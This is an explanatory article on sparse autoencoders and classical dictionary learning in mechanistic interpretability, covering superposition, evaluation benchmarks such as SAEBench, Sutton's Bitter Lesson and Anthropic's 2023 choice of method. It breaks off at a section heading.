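# Scaling versus hand-designed methods in mechanistic interpretability

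## Dictionary learning, sparse autoencoders and what "scaling" means

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. Much of their work since 2023 has relied on the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the numbers inside a network into a large set of simpler components. Sparse autoencoders belong to an older family of methods called dictionary learning. Researchers disagree about how much of the tool's success comes from data and computation, and how much a better-designed method could add.

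### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many interpretability experiments use, an activation has 2,304 entries. Image models also compute activations, either for a whole image or for a patch of it.

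Neurons, the individual entries of such a vector, mostly can't be interpreted one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers usually look instead for features, which are directions in the space of activations, each taken to stand for one property of the input. A direction can involve many neurons. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as though gender had a direction of its own.

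A space with d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more than d features anyway, by giving them directions that overlap a little. This causes interference, where an active feature makes the features that overlap with it look slightly active too. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, meaning that each was active on fewer inputs, the network represented more of them, with some overlap.

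Sparsity matters because interference causes errors only when overlapping features are active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two on-off features stored in a single number. One feature adds 1 and the other subtracts 1. Reading positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second gives the right answer unless both are on, when they cancel. If each feature is independently on for 1% of inputs, both are on for one input in 10,000, and this readout recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear readout recovers at most half, however sparse the features are.

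Superposition can happen, but it is less certain that it explains how large language models work, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class it as a hypothesis there in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Even without superposition, neurons can respond to unrelated things and dictionary methods can find interpretable features. Bricken and colleagues illustrate the first point with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the mixed neuron. Interference between features may also be more than noise. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, their overlap can reinforce the signal.

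### The dictionary learning problem

Suppose that the hypothesis does hold, and that each activation is a weighted sum of a few feature directions. The directions are unknown, and so are the weights. Dictionary learning tries to recover both from the activations alone. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, write it as follows. Put n activations side by side as the columns of a matrix Y. Then find a matrix D, whose m columns are the atoms, and a matrix X, whose columns are the sparse codes, that

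minimise ‖Y − DX‖², with ‖dᵢ‖ = 1 for every atom and ‖xⱼ‖₀ ≤ k for every sample.

Dictionary learning minimises the sum of squared differences between the activations and their reconstructions. The symbol ‖x‖₀ counts the non-zero entries of x, so each activation may use at most k atoms. There are more atoms than dimensions (m > d), and far more samples than atoms.

Without the limit k, infinitely many pairs of D and X fit the data equally well, and there is no basis for preferring the pair that generated it. Fixing the atoms to unit length makes the size of a coefficient meaningful, since otherwise doubling an atom and halving its coefficients would give the same result.

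Even when the right dictionary is known, finding the best code for one activation is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. With 10,000 atoms and k = 20, there are about 10⁶¹ possible sets of atoms, so every practical method only approximates the best code.

### Two ways of attacking it

The classical approach is alternating optimisation. It starts with some dictionary, solves for the codes while holding the dictionary fixed, then improves the atoms while holding the pattern of codes fixed. It repeats both steps until the error stops falling. K-SVD, the best-known algorithm of this type, improves the atoms one at a time using a singular value decomposition.

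Matching pursuit is a common way to compute the codes. It picks the atom that has the largest inner product with the activation and subtracts that atom's contribution. It then repeats this on what is left, called the residual, until it has used k atoms. A refinement called orthogonal matching pursuit recomputes all the coefficients together after each pick.

A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a fixed formula. For an activation y it computes a code x and a reconstruction ŷ:

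x = ReLU(E(y − b) + c)

ŷ = Dx + b

The first line is the encoder. E is a matrix with one row per latent, c and b are vectors of constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second line is the decoder, and its matrix D is the dictionary, with the same meaning as before. Gradient descent adjusts E, D, b and c together, a small step at a time, to reduce the average over the training data of

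‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖x‖₁

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and λ sets how heavily they count. Penalising the number of non-zero coefficients would match the original problem better. But as Barez and colleagues explain, the derivative of that count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. The substitute has a side effect, called shrinkage: it pulls down coefficients that ought to stay large. It also makes the unit-length rule essential, since otherwise the autoencoder could lower its penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the atoms, with no gain in sparsity.

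The TopK variant drops the penalty. It computes E(y − b) + c, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Makhzani and Frey introduced the idea in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2014) for small images of handwritten digits and toys, with an encoder that reused the atoms as its rows. They already argued that the method suits problems too large for conventional sparse coding, because encoding takes only a matrix multiplication and a sort.

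Makhzani and Frey also derived their autoencoder from a classical algorithm, which makes the two approaches look more closely related. The classical algorithm guesses the active atoms from their inner products with the input, solves for the coefficients, uses the remaining error to revise its guess, and repeats. The autoencoder uses only the first guess, and training shapes the dictionary so that this guess is good enough. The amortisation gap is the accuracy it still loses by predicting a code in one pass instead of solving for one.

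### Three atoms worked by hand

Suppose a dictionary has three unit-length atoms in a plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and d₃ = (0, 1), and the code can use k = 2 of them. The activation is y = d₁ + d₃ = (1, 1). The dictionary is already correct, so only the code has to be found.

A one-pass top-2 encoder whose rows equal the atoms gives d₁, d₂ and d₃ scores of 1, 1.4 and 1. The highest score goes to d₂, the only atom not used to make y. Its score is the sum of its overlaps with d₁ (0.8) and d₃ (0.6). The other two atoms tie for second. If the encoder selects d₁, the reconstruction is 1.4d₂ + d₁ = (2.12, 0.84), with a squared error of 1.12² + 0.16² = 1.28. If it selects d₃, the error is 0.72. A reconstruction of all zeros has an error of 2.

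Matching pursuit starts with the same mistake, picking d₂ with coefficient 1.4. Subtracting 1.4d₂ = (1.12, 0.84) leaves a residual of (−0.12, 0.16). Of the three atoms, d₃ now has the largest inner product with the residual, 0.16. Subtracting 0.16d₃ leaves (−0.12, 0), for a squared error of 0.0144. Refitting the two coefficients together gives 1.25d₂ + 0.25d₃, which is exactly (1, 1).

| Procedure | Atoms used | Coefficients | Squared error |
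|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, tie goes to d₁ | d₂, d₁ | 1.4, 1 | 1.28 |
| One pass, tie goes to d₃ | d₂, d₃ | 1.4, 1 | 0.72 |
| Matching pursuit | d₂, d₃ | 1.4, 0.16 | 0.0144 |
| Matching pursuit, refitted | d₂, d₃ | 1.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| How y was made | d₁, d₃ | 1, 1 | 0 |

The middle three rows use the same dictionary and the same two atoms, so the drop in error from 0.72 to zero comes entirely from better inference. Comparing two dictionaries by their reconstruction error therefore also compares their encoders.

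The last two rows are a bigger problem for interpretability, because both codes have zero error but identify different features in y. If d₁ stood for French, d₂ for Quebec and d₃ for law, the refitted code would represent a French legal text as strongly about Quebec, slightly about law and not in French. The ‖x‖₁ penalty doesn't help, because it is lower for this wrong code, whose coefficients add up to 1.5, than for the true code, whose coefficients add up to 2.

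Learning the encoder's rows separately from the atoms, as modern sparse autoencoders do, isn't enough to solve this case with a ReLU encoder. The point (0.8, 0.6) lies inside the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so a latent that applies one threshold to one weighted sum cannot be active at that point and inactive at all three corners, whatever its weights.

The example also makes wrong answers unusually easy to find because it has only two dimensions. In a plane, any two atoms that aren't parallel can rebuild any vector, so a limit of two atoms rules nothing out. In 2,304 dimensions, a wrong set of twenty atoms will rarely fit an activation exactly. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest overlap between any two of its atoms. Valentin and colleagues cite a classical result that a sparse code is unique and recoverable if k < ½(1 + 1/μ). In the example μ is 0.8, so the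 right-hand side is 1.125 and the guarantee covers only k = 1. Makhzani and Frey give a separate condition for finding the right atoms in a single pass, that kμ be no more than half the ratio of the smallest active coefficient to the largest. The example fails this condition because kμ is 1.6 and the limit is 0.5.

The first guarantee doesn't cover real dictionaries either. Atoms cannot all be orthogonal when they outnumber the dimensions, and for a dictionary several times wider than Gemma-2-2B's activations, even the best possible arrangement guarantees recovery only up to a k in the twenties. Barez and colleagues report that k is commonly set between 32 and 150. Those dictionaries may still be correct, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and coherence depends only on the most similar pair of atoms. But reading the atoms as the network's own features requires some other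 kind of evidence besides low error. Shi and colleagues reach the same view from identifiability theory, arguing that accurate reconstruction alone cannot distinguish between different hidden explanations of the same data.

### Sutton's argument

The best-known case for betting on scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay that isn't about interpretability. Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, by a large margin. He argues that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount they have will stay the same, so they improve systems by building in human knowledge. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge makes it harder to use.

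Sutton draws his evidence from the history of AI. In 1997 a chess program built on massive, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed edge detectors with neural networks that learn their own filters. Sutton argues that in each field built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search or learning. He concedes that building in knowledge and scaling up computation need not conflict in principle, but argues that in practice they compete for researchers' time.

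Sutton chose these four fields after the results were known, and the essay does not test how general the pattern is. The strength of its claim is also open to interpretation. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a soft reading, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, from a hard one, that scale is all anyone needs. Rogers also points out that large language models depend on enormous quantities of human writing, and quotes Sutton's September 2025 description of them as both a way of using massive computation and a way of putting in lots of human knowledge.

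On a literal reading, Sutton's essay favours K-SVD, a dictionary learning algorithm from signal processing, over the sparse autoencoder. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation. K-SVD uses both, since it learns its atoms from data and searches for its codes, whereas the autoencoder learns from data but computes its codes without a search. The autoencoder may seem at first to fit the essay better because it is a simple network trained by gradient descent on as much data as possible. K-SVD is more elaborate, but unlike a chess program that encodes a grandmaster's rules, it has no concepts specified by hand.

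Autoencoders encode activations with little computation, so they can cover more activations with a fixed amount of it. That is a good argument for them, but Sutton's essay can't settle it, because it concerns where to use computation and depends on how fast people can make the alternatives run. Others stretch the essay further. *Intentional design*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes using an understanding of what a network is learning to guide its training. It claims this plan is on "the right side of the Bitter Lesson" because it puts more computation into backpropagation.

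### Scaling what, and designing what

"Scaling" can refer to several quantities that an experimenter can change separately, including the amount of training data and the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on the same layer of 512 neurons. Larger dictionaries need more data because there are more atoms to estimate. Valentin and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of samples that grows with the square of the number of atoms, and also grows with the noise. If the bound's assumptions hold, chiefly that coefficients and noise are Gaussian, then doubling the size of the dictionary requires at least four times the data. The experimenter chooses the dictionary size m, which, as Shi and colleagues stress, is different from the unknown number of features the network represents.

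The two approaches differ most in a third quantity, computation per activation. A sparse autoencoder encodes an activation with one matrix multiplication, while matching pursuit takes k rounds of selection and subtraction. An encoder with more layers would fall between them. With a fixed compute budget, using more computation per activation means processing fewer activations, unless the extra computation is small.

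The last thing to scale is the work of interpreting the dictionary's atoms. An atom is a list of numbers, so someone has to work out what it stands for. Researchers now mostly leave this to a language model, which reads passages where the latent is active and writes a description. They can scale this step by using a larger model or showing it more passages. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about 1,300 dollars with Llama 3.1 or 8,500 dollars with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024, compared with about 200,000 dollars using earlier methods. At either model's price, a description costs less than a cent, so a project can choose to pay for a better explainer.

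"Hand-designed" is just as loose a term. If it refers to the algorithm, every method qualifies. People chose to make matching pursuit greedy, to give the encoder of a sparse autoencoder one layer, and to have TopK keep exactly k entries. Gradient descent learns the weights of a sparse autoencoder but doesn't change those design choices.

It can also refer to assumptions about how concepts are structured. Basic dictionary learning already makes strong assumptions: an activation is a sum of parts, few parts are present at once, and each part is a single direction. The last assumption may fail even for ordinary concepts. Shi and colleagues discuss evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, although researchers dispute whether the circle is one feature or several correlated ones. Some methods also assume, for instance, that general concepts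 contain specific ones.

In the strongest sense, a method is hand-designed when people choose in advance which concepts to look for. A linear probe, for example, is a classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one named property, such as whether a text is in French. Sutton most directly attacks this practice of building in the content. He holds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods for finding that complexity. This is a serious objection to using probes to find everything a network represents, since nobody can label a concept they haven't thought of. It matters much less when a researcher wants to know whether a network represents one particular concept and already has the labels.

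## How the quality of learned features is measured

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers judge dictionaries by indirect measures. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight of these measures and has become the standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders. A dictionary can score well on any one of them and still be poor in some other way.

### Explained variance

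Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from guessing the mean activation ȳ every time:

explained variance = 1 − E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²

E is the average over activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and using the mean activation as every reconstruction scores 0. Some papers report only the fraction, as normalised error.

A reconstruction score means little unless L0, the average number of atoms used per activation, is fixed, because using more atoms makes reconstruction easier. For example, SAEBench includes principal component analysis (PCA), which finds as many orthogonal directions as the space has dimensions. PCA reconstructs every activation perfectly, but for Gemma-2-2B it uses about 2,304 directions for each one.

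Fixing L0 isn't enough to make dictionaries of different sizes comparable either. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) gives the limiting case of an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1. Such a dictionary can have an atom in every direction, so a single atom with the right coefficient reconstructs any activation exactly. The resulting code explains nothing, because it is just the original activation written another way. The effect is milder at ordinary sizes, where doubling the number of atoms adds about one bit of information per active atom, since the encoder has twice as many to choose from. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare reconstruction errors across dictionary sizes.

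### Loss recovered

Explained variance treats all errors of the same size alike, although some matter much more to the network than others. Loss recovered tests the effect on the network's predictions. The researcher runs the model, replaces the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, and lets the later layers continue from there. With H for the model's average loss when predicting the next token,

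loss recovered = (H_zero − H_reconstruction) / (H_zero − H_original)

where H_zero is the loss when the activation is set to zero. The usual place to do this is the residual stream, the running total that carries information from each layer to the next. Setting it to zero wipes out everything the earlier layers computed, so H_zero is enormous and even a poor reconstruction looks good beside it.

Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, which rises to 12 when the activations are replaced with zeros and to 2.18 when they are replaced with the reconstruction. The score is (12 − 2.18)/(12 − 2), or 98.2%. With a different baseline whose loss is 4, the same reconstruction would score 91%.

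OpenAI's largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing the activations. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. By that standard, GPT-4 with the reconstruction substituted in was only as good as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Both figures describe the same dictionary and the same loss. The choice of baseline can't change which of two dictionaries for the same layer ranks higher, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether a dictionary captures enough of a model to be relied on.

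Like explained variance, loss recovered gives full marks to the infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1.

### Automated interpretability scores

Researchers score a latent's description by having a language model use it to predict where the latent is active. In the original method, called simulation, the model predicts the activation strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. SAEBench uses a cheaper method called detection, in which the model predicts only whether a passage activates the latent at all. It samples 1,000 latents and has GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write and judge their descriptions. Each latent's test has 14 passages: two that activate it most strongly, two sampled in proportion to activation, and ten chosen at random.

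The score is the judge's accuracy, so its baseline is high. Because a random passage rarely activates a sparse latent, a judge that always answered "no" would be correct about 10 times in 14, or 71%. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports scores of 79% for a standard Gemma-2-2B autoencoder and 69% for one with random weights and the same L0.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared the scores from several methods with human ratings of 81 feature descriptions. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with the human ratings, at 0.69. In this method, the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and says whether the right tokens are marked. The correlation was 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, and 0.34 and 0.32 for two other methods.

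These scores measure how well a description fits the test examples, so they depend on which examples are chosen. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well although it is far too broad, because the scoring method depended more on covering active cases than on excluding inactive ones. They expect this problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific. Descriptions can also be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that when the describing model is shown only a latent's strongest activations, its descriptions are precise but fail on weaker activations. A test that also uses only the strongest activations won't reveal this failure.

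Some features have a clear effect on the output but no simple pattern in the input. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, yet its detection score was only 0.6. For such cases they propose intervention scoring, which activates the latent while the model writes and then tests whether the description becomes easier to predict from the resulting text.

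### Tests that start from a chosen concept

The remaining measures test for particular concepts, such as a language or a profession, for which labelled data exist. They cannot assess the other features, which make up nearly all of the dictionary.

**Sparse probing** tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. SAEBench finds the latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a linear classifier on the top one, two or five. The score is its accuracy on new texts, averaged over 35 tasks from five datasets. OpenAI's version tries every latent on its own and keeps the one with the lowest classification loss:

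min over i, w, b of −E[ t log σ(wzᵢ + b) + (1 − t) log(1 − σ(wzᵢ + b)) ]

where zᵢ is the value of latent i before TopK is applied, t is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and σ turns any number into a probability. A good score means that the dictionary has a latent close to something people thought to label. A low score could mean that the dictionary is bad or that the network divides up the world differently.

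The **absorption** metric measures a failure that sparsity encourages. Every pig is a mammal, so if a dictionary has a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent, both should activate on text about pigs. If the second latent comes to mean "mammal except pig", only the first has to activate. This makes the code sparser, but the mammal latent now has an exception that its description doesn't reveal.

SAEBench tests for absorption with the first letters of tokens. It trains a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations, and treats the probe's direction as the true feature. Sparse probing then identifies the main latents for that letter. For tokens where the probe is right but the main latents supply less of its direction than the activation contains, the absorption score is

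contribution of other latents / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents)

with each contribution measured along the probe's direction. If the main latent for S supplies 2 units on the token "snake" and a snake latent supplies 3, the score is 0.6. All other tokens score 0, and the final figure is an average over the tokens that the probe classifies correctly. At SAEBench's default settings, any latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing, so some of the score may come from ordinary overlap between atoms.

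**Spurious correlation removal** tests whether a dictionary keeps two concepts apart. Take a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. It can use gender as a shortcut. SAEBench finds the latents most associated with gender, sets them to zero, and tests the classifier on biographies where gender and profession are independent. The score is

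(A_removed − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased)

where A_biased is the classifier's accuracy before the change, A_removed its accuracy afterwards, and A_ideal the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession directly. An improvement from 65% to 80%, with an ideal of 95%, would score 0.5. The result depends on how many latents are removed. Karvonen and colleagues tried between 5 and 500 and mainly report 20, as a number that a person could inspect. A related measure, targeted probe perturbation, removes the latents for one class and compares the damage to that class's classifier with the damage to the others.

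**RAVEL** tests whether one attribute can be changed without changing others. SAEBench encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies selected latent values from Tokyo to Paris, and lets the model continue. Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same. An optimiser chooses the latents using 7,000 labelled examples, so the test measures how well a dictionary can separate attributes with supervision. A dictionary can also score well without fully isolating a concept because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, steering a few important latents may change the model's answer even when many other latents carry the same concept.

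### Tests with known answers

With synthetic data, the researcher chooses the true atoms and can compare the learned ones with them directly. The basic comparison is cosine similarity, which for unit-length atoms is their inner product: 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. To score a whole dictionary, an algorithm pairs learned atoms wⱼ with true atoms dᵢ one to one, so as to make the total similarity as high as possible. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average over those pairs:

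MCC = (1/p) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

where p is the number of pairs.

The one-to-one rule only partly prevents a dictionary from earning credit for multiple copies of one feature. In the worked example, the true atoms are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). A learned dictionary with two copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1) misses (0.8, 0.6), but its matched pairs still have similarities of 1, 0.8 and 1, for an MCC of 0.93. It also helps to report uniqueness, the number of different true atoms that are the best match for some learned atom, divided by the number of learned atoms. In this example, uniqueness is two thirds.

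MCC applies only to the atoms. To evaluate the codes, researchers treat each latent as a detector for its closest true feature and compute the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the latent's activations that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects).

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) applied these measures to 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time, some tend to occur together, and many belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only when its general parent is. Autoencoders that encode by matching pursuit had the highest explained variance of the five types tested but recovered the true features poorly. With the features packed into fewer dimensions, these autoencoders reconstructed the activations better, but their MCC and F1 fell. More overlap between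 features gives a flexible encoder more ways to fit an activation with the wrong atoms, as in the example of the French legal text. This is strong evidence against ranking different encoders by explained variance alone.

The best autoencoder reached an F1 of about 0.88, whereas supervised probes reached 0.97, so the autoencoder missed some information that was available. But every artificial feature was defined as a single direction, and nobody knows how closely the chosen hierarchies and correlations resemble those in a language model.

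Board games offer a compromise, since the network is real and the researcher knows the state of the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models, one trained on 16 million chess games and the other on 20 million games of Othello. The training data contained only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that such models represent the state of the board internally. The paper defined 768 yes-or-no properties for chess, one for each type of piece on each square, and 128 for Othello. It scored the dictionaries against these properties in two ways.

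Coverage takes the single latent that best detects each property, and averages the F1 scores:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ max F1(latent i above threshold t, property g)

The sum runs over all properties g in the set G, and the maximum over latents and thresholds. Board reconstruction can use several latents to predict the same property. It finds every latent that indicates a property with at least 95% precision on 1,000 games, predicts the property whenever one of them is active, and computes the F1 score for whole boards from another 1,000 games.

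| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders captured most of the board, but seldom with one latent per property. A latent for a common arrangement of several pieces can help reconstruct the board but score poorly on coverage. Such latents may be a fault of the dictionary, or the model may represent arrangements as well as single pieces. The researchers chose the properties themselves, and they can't tell from the board alone how the model divides it into features.

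The tests picked up differences that the usual measures missed. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked the same on L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones had better coverage and reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues count this in favour of their measures because they expected larger dictionaries to be better, but a study of scaling has to test that expectation.

### SAEBench's design and reliability

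SAEBench covers over 200 autoencoders of seven types, including ReLU and TopK. Karvonen and colleagues trained them on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They used the same 500 million tokens in the same order for every autoencoder. Each has about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. The researchers also scored Gemma Scope, a set of ready-made autoencoders from Google DeepMind with up to a million latents.

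The suite also includes an unlearning test, which uses latents to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology while preserving its other knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the results into one score because the weights would be arbitrary and the measures often disagree. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders ranked first on several concept tests, but their reconstruction was below average.

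Chanin audited six of the suite's measures. One check shuffled an autoencoder's atoms, so that each latent was active on the same texts as before but had the wrong direction. A measure of whether the directions are right should give a much worse score after the shuffle.

| Measure | Original | Atoms shuffled | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.012 |
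| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | 0.031 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.004 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores didn't change, because both methods use only the encoder's output. They can show that latents are active in sensible places, but not that the network uses the atoms as directions. The last column gives the score difference needed to tell two autoencoders apart with 95% confidence when each is scored once. Chanin estimated it by scoring a 65,000-latent dictionary five times.

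Spurious correlation removal does depend on the atoms, but its agreement with MCC changes with the number of latents removed. Across 35 autoencoders trained on synthetic data, its rank correlation with MCC was 0.65 when ten latents were removed and −0.64 when 500 were. Even with ten removed, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Sparse probing did better, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 for features within the dictionary's capacity, but its scores varied little between autoencoders. With 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

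Random variation in training also adds noise to the scores. Chanin trained four similar variants of one autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, three times each from different random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants better than chance, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures. On spurious correlation removal with ten latents, a different variant scored highest in each of the three rounds. Small design differences are therefore easiest to detect with reconstruction measures, but the synthetic tests show that these measures can favour the wrong dictionary.

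### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A comparison between methods should use the same layer of the same model. In Gemma Scope, sparse probing scores rise at later layers, and the unlearning score falls to nearly zero at the last layer tested. The comparison should also match L0, preferably at several values, because most scores change with sparsity and no single L0 is best for all of them. Dictionary size has to match too, because larger dictionaries in SAEBench usually improved loss recovered and automated interpretability but made absorption worse.

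Training tokens and total compute are harder to equalise. SAEBench fixes the number of tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues note that compute then grows in proportion to dictionary size, so the largest dictionaries received about 16 times as much as the smallest. Compute also depends on the encoder. For Gemma-2-2B and 16,384 latents, a one-pass encoder needs about 38 million multiplications per activation. Matching pursuit in its simplest form repeats that work in every round, so with k = 20 it needs about 750 million. This computation is needed whenever someone uses the dictionary, even after training.

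Comparing methods at equal tokens favours the one with the slower encoder, while comparing them at equal compute favours the one with the faster encoder, so a convincing evaluation reports both. Running time is a poor substitute for counting operations because it depends heavily on the implementation. The Stanford AI Lab estimates that a naive version of K-SVD would need over 30 days for a job that the lab's modified version finishes in eight minutes.

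## Anthropic's 2023 choice of a sparse autoencoder over classical algorithms

Interpretability researchers settled on the sparse autoencoder in 2023, two years before the SAEBench benchmark appeared. Anthropic made most of the case for it, after trying classical dictionary learning and dropping it. The company explained its reasons only briefly in print, and that year's experiments compared autoencoders mostly with methods simpler than K-SVD, a classical dictionary learning algorithm.

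### First results on artificial data

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, had proposed the method a year earlier in a preliminary report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They generated artificial activations from twice as many known features as there were dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They trained a ReLU autoencoder with the ‖x‖₁ penalty to reconstruct the data.

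The three researchers had thought that such a simple method might reconstruct the data well with the wrong atoms. This happened when the penalty was too weak, but with a suitable penalty the atoms closely matched the true features. The penalty could vary almost tenfold, and the dictionary could be up to eight times too large, with little harm to the result. However, the measure didn't penalize oversized dictionaries, because it averaged the similarity between each true feature and its closest atom and ignored surplus atoms. The researchers concluded that "fancy sparse coding methods" were unnecessary for recovering the features, at least on artificial data, but they didn't run any such methods for comparison.

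Their results on a small six-layer language model were much weaker. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features, whereas on artificial data they had learned similar ones. A follow-up, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* (2023), attributed the weaker results to severely undertrained autoencoders. It reported results much closer to the artificial case, and roughly 600 features that were easy to label. But it also used a new, tiny language model, with 64 neurons in the layer under study, so it doesn't isolate the effect of longer training.

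### Anthropic's two reasons

*Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023), an independent replication, reports that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic also replicated the results on artificial data. His team was also using a classical algorithm at the time. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes tests on artificial 32-dimensional data with a version of the method of optimal directions, which alternates like K-SVD but refits all the atoms at once. In the same update, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah leaned towards autoencoders but had a serious reservation that they were more fragile and more sensitive to their settings. They hoped to find a method that trained as consistently as the classical ones but kept the autoencoder's advantage of "only finding true features".

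In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken and colleagues write that they tried several classical methods before deciding on the sparse autoencoder, which they call a "weak dictionary learning algorithm". They give two reasons for this choice. First, an autoencoder can train on very large datasets, which they believe is necessary to find the features of a model trained on varied text. Second, iterative methods may be "too strong", meaning they could recover features that the network itself can't access from its activations.

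Bricken and colleagues report that their features are typically active on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens. A sample of a million activations would contain about a thousand examples of a feature at the common end of that range but only one of a feature at the rare end, which is too few for any algorithm to learn its direction reliably. A sample of eight billion would contain about 8,000 examples of the rare feature.

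This is a good argument for using a lot of data, and it favours autoencoders as long as classical algorithms can't process similar amounts. Whether they can depends partly on the implementation, and the fast version of K-SVD from the Stanford AI Lab did not exist at the time. Autoencoders also need a lot of compute at scale. Bricken and colleagues consider a layer of 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as wide. The autoencoder would have about 20 billion parameters, and they think training it could take more compute than training the original model.

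The paper also mentions, without giving figures, that standard dictionary learning methods had significant problems with overfitting, meaning that they fitted the training activations better than new ones. This may not be a separate objection from their slowness, because a slow algorithm gets through fewer activations, and fewer activations per atom make overfitting more likely. A faster implementation might then reduce the problem without any change to the method.

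### The evidence that more data helped

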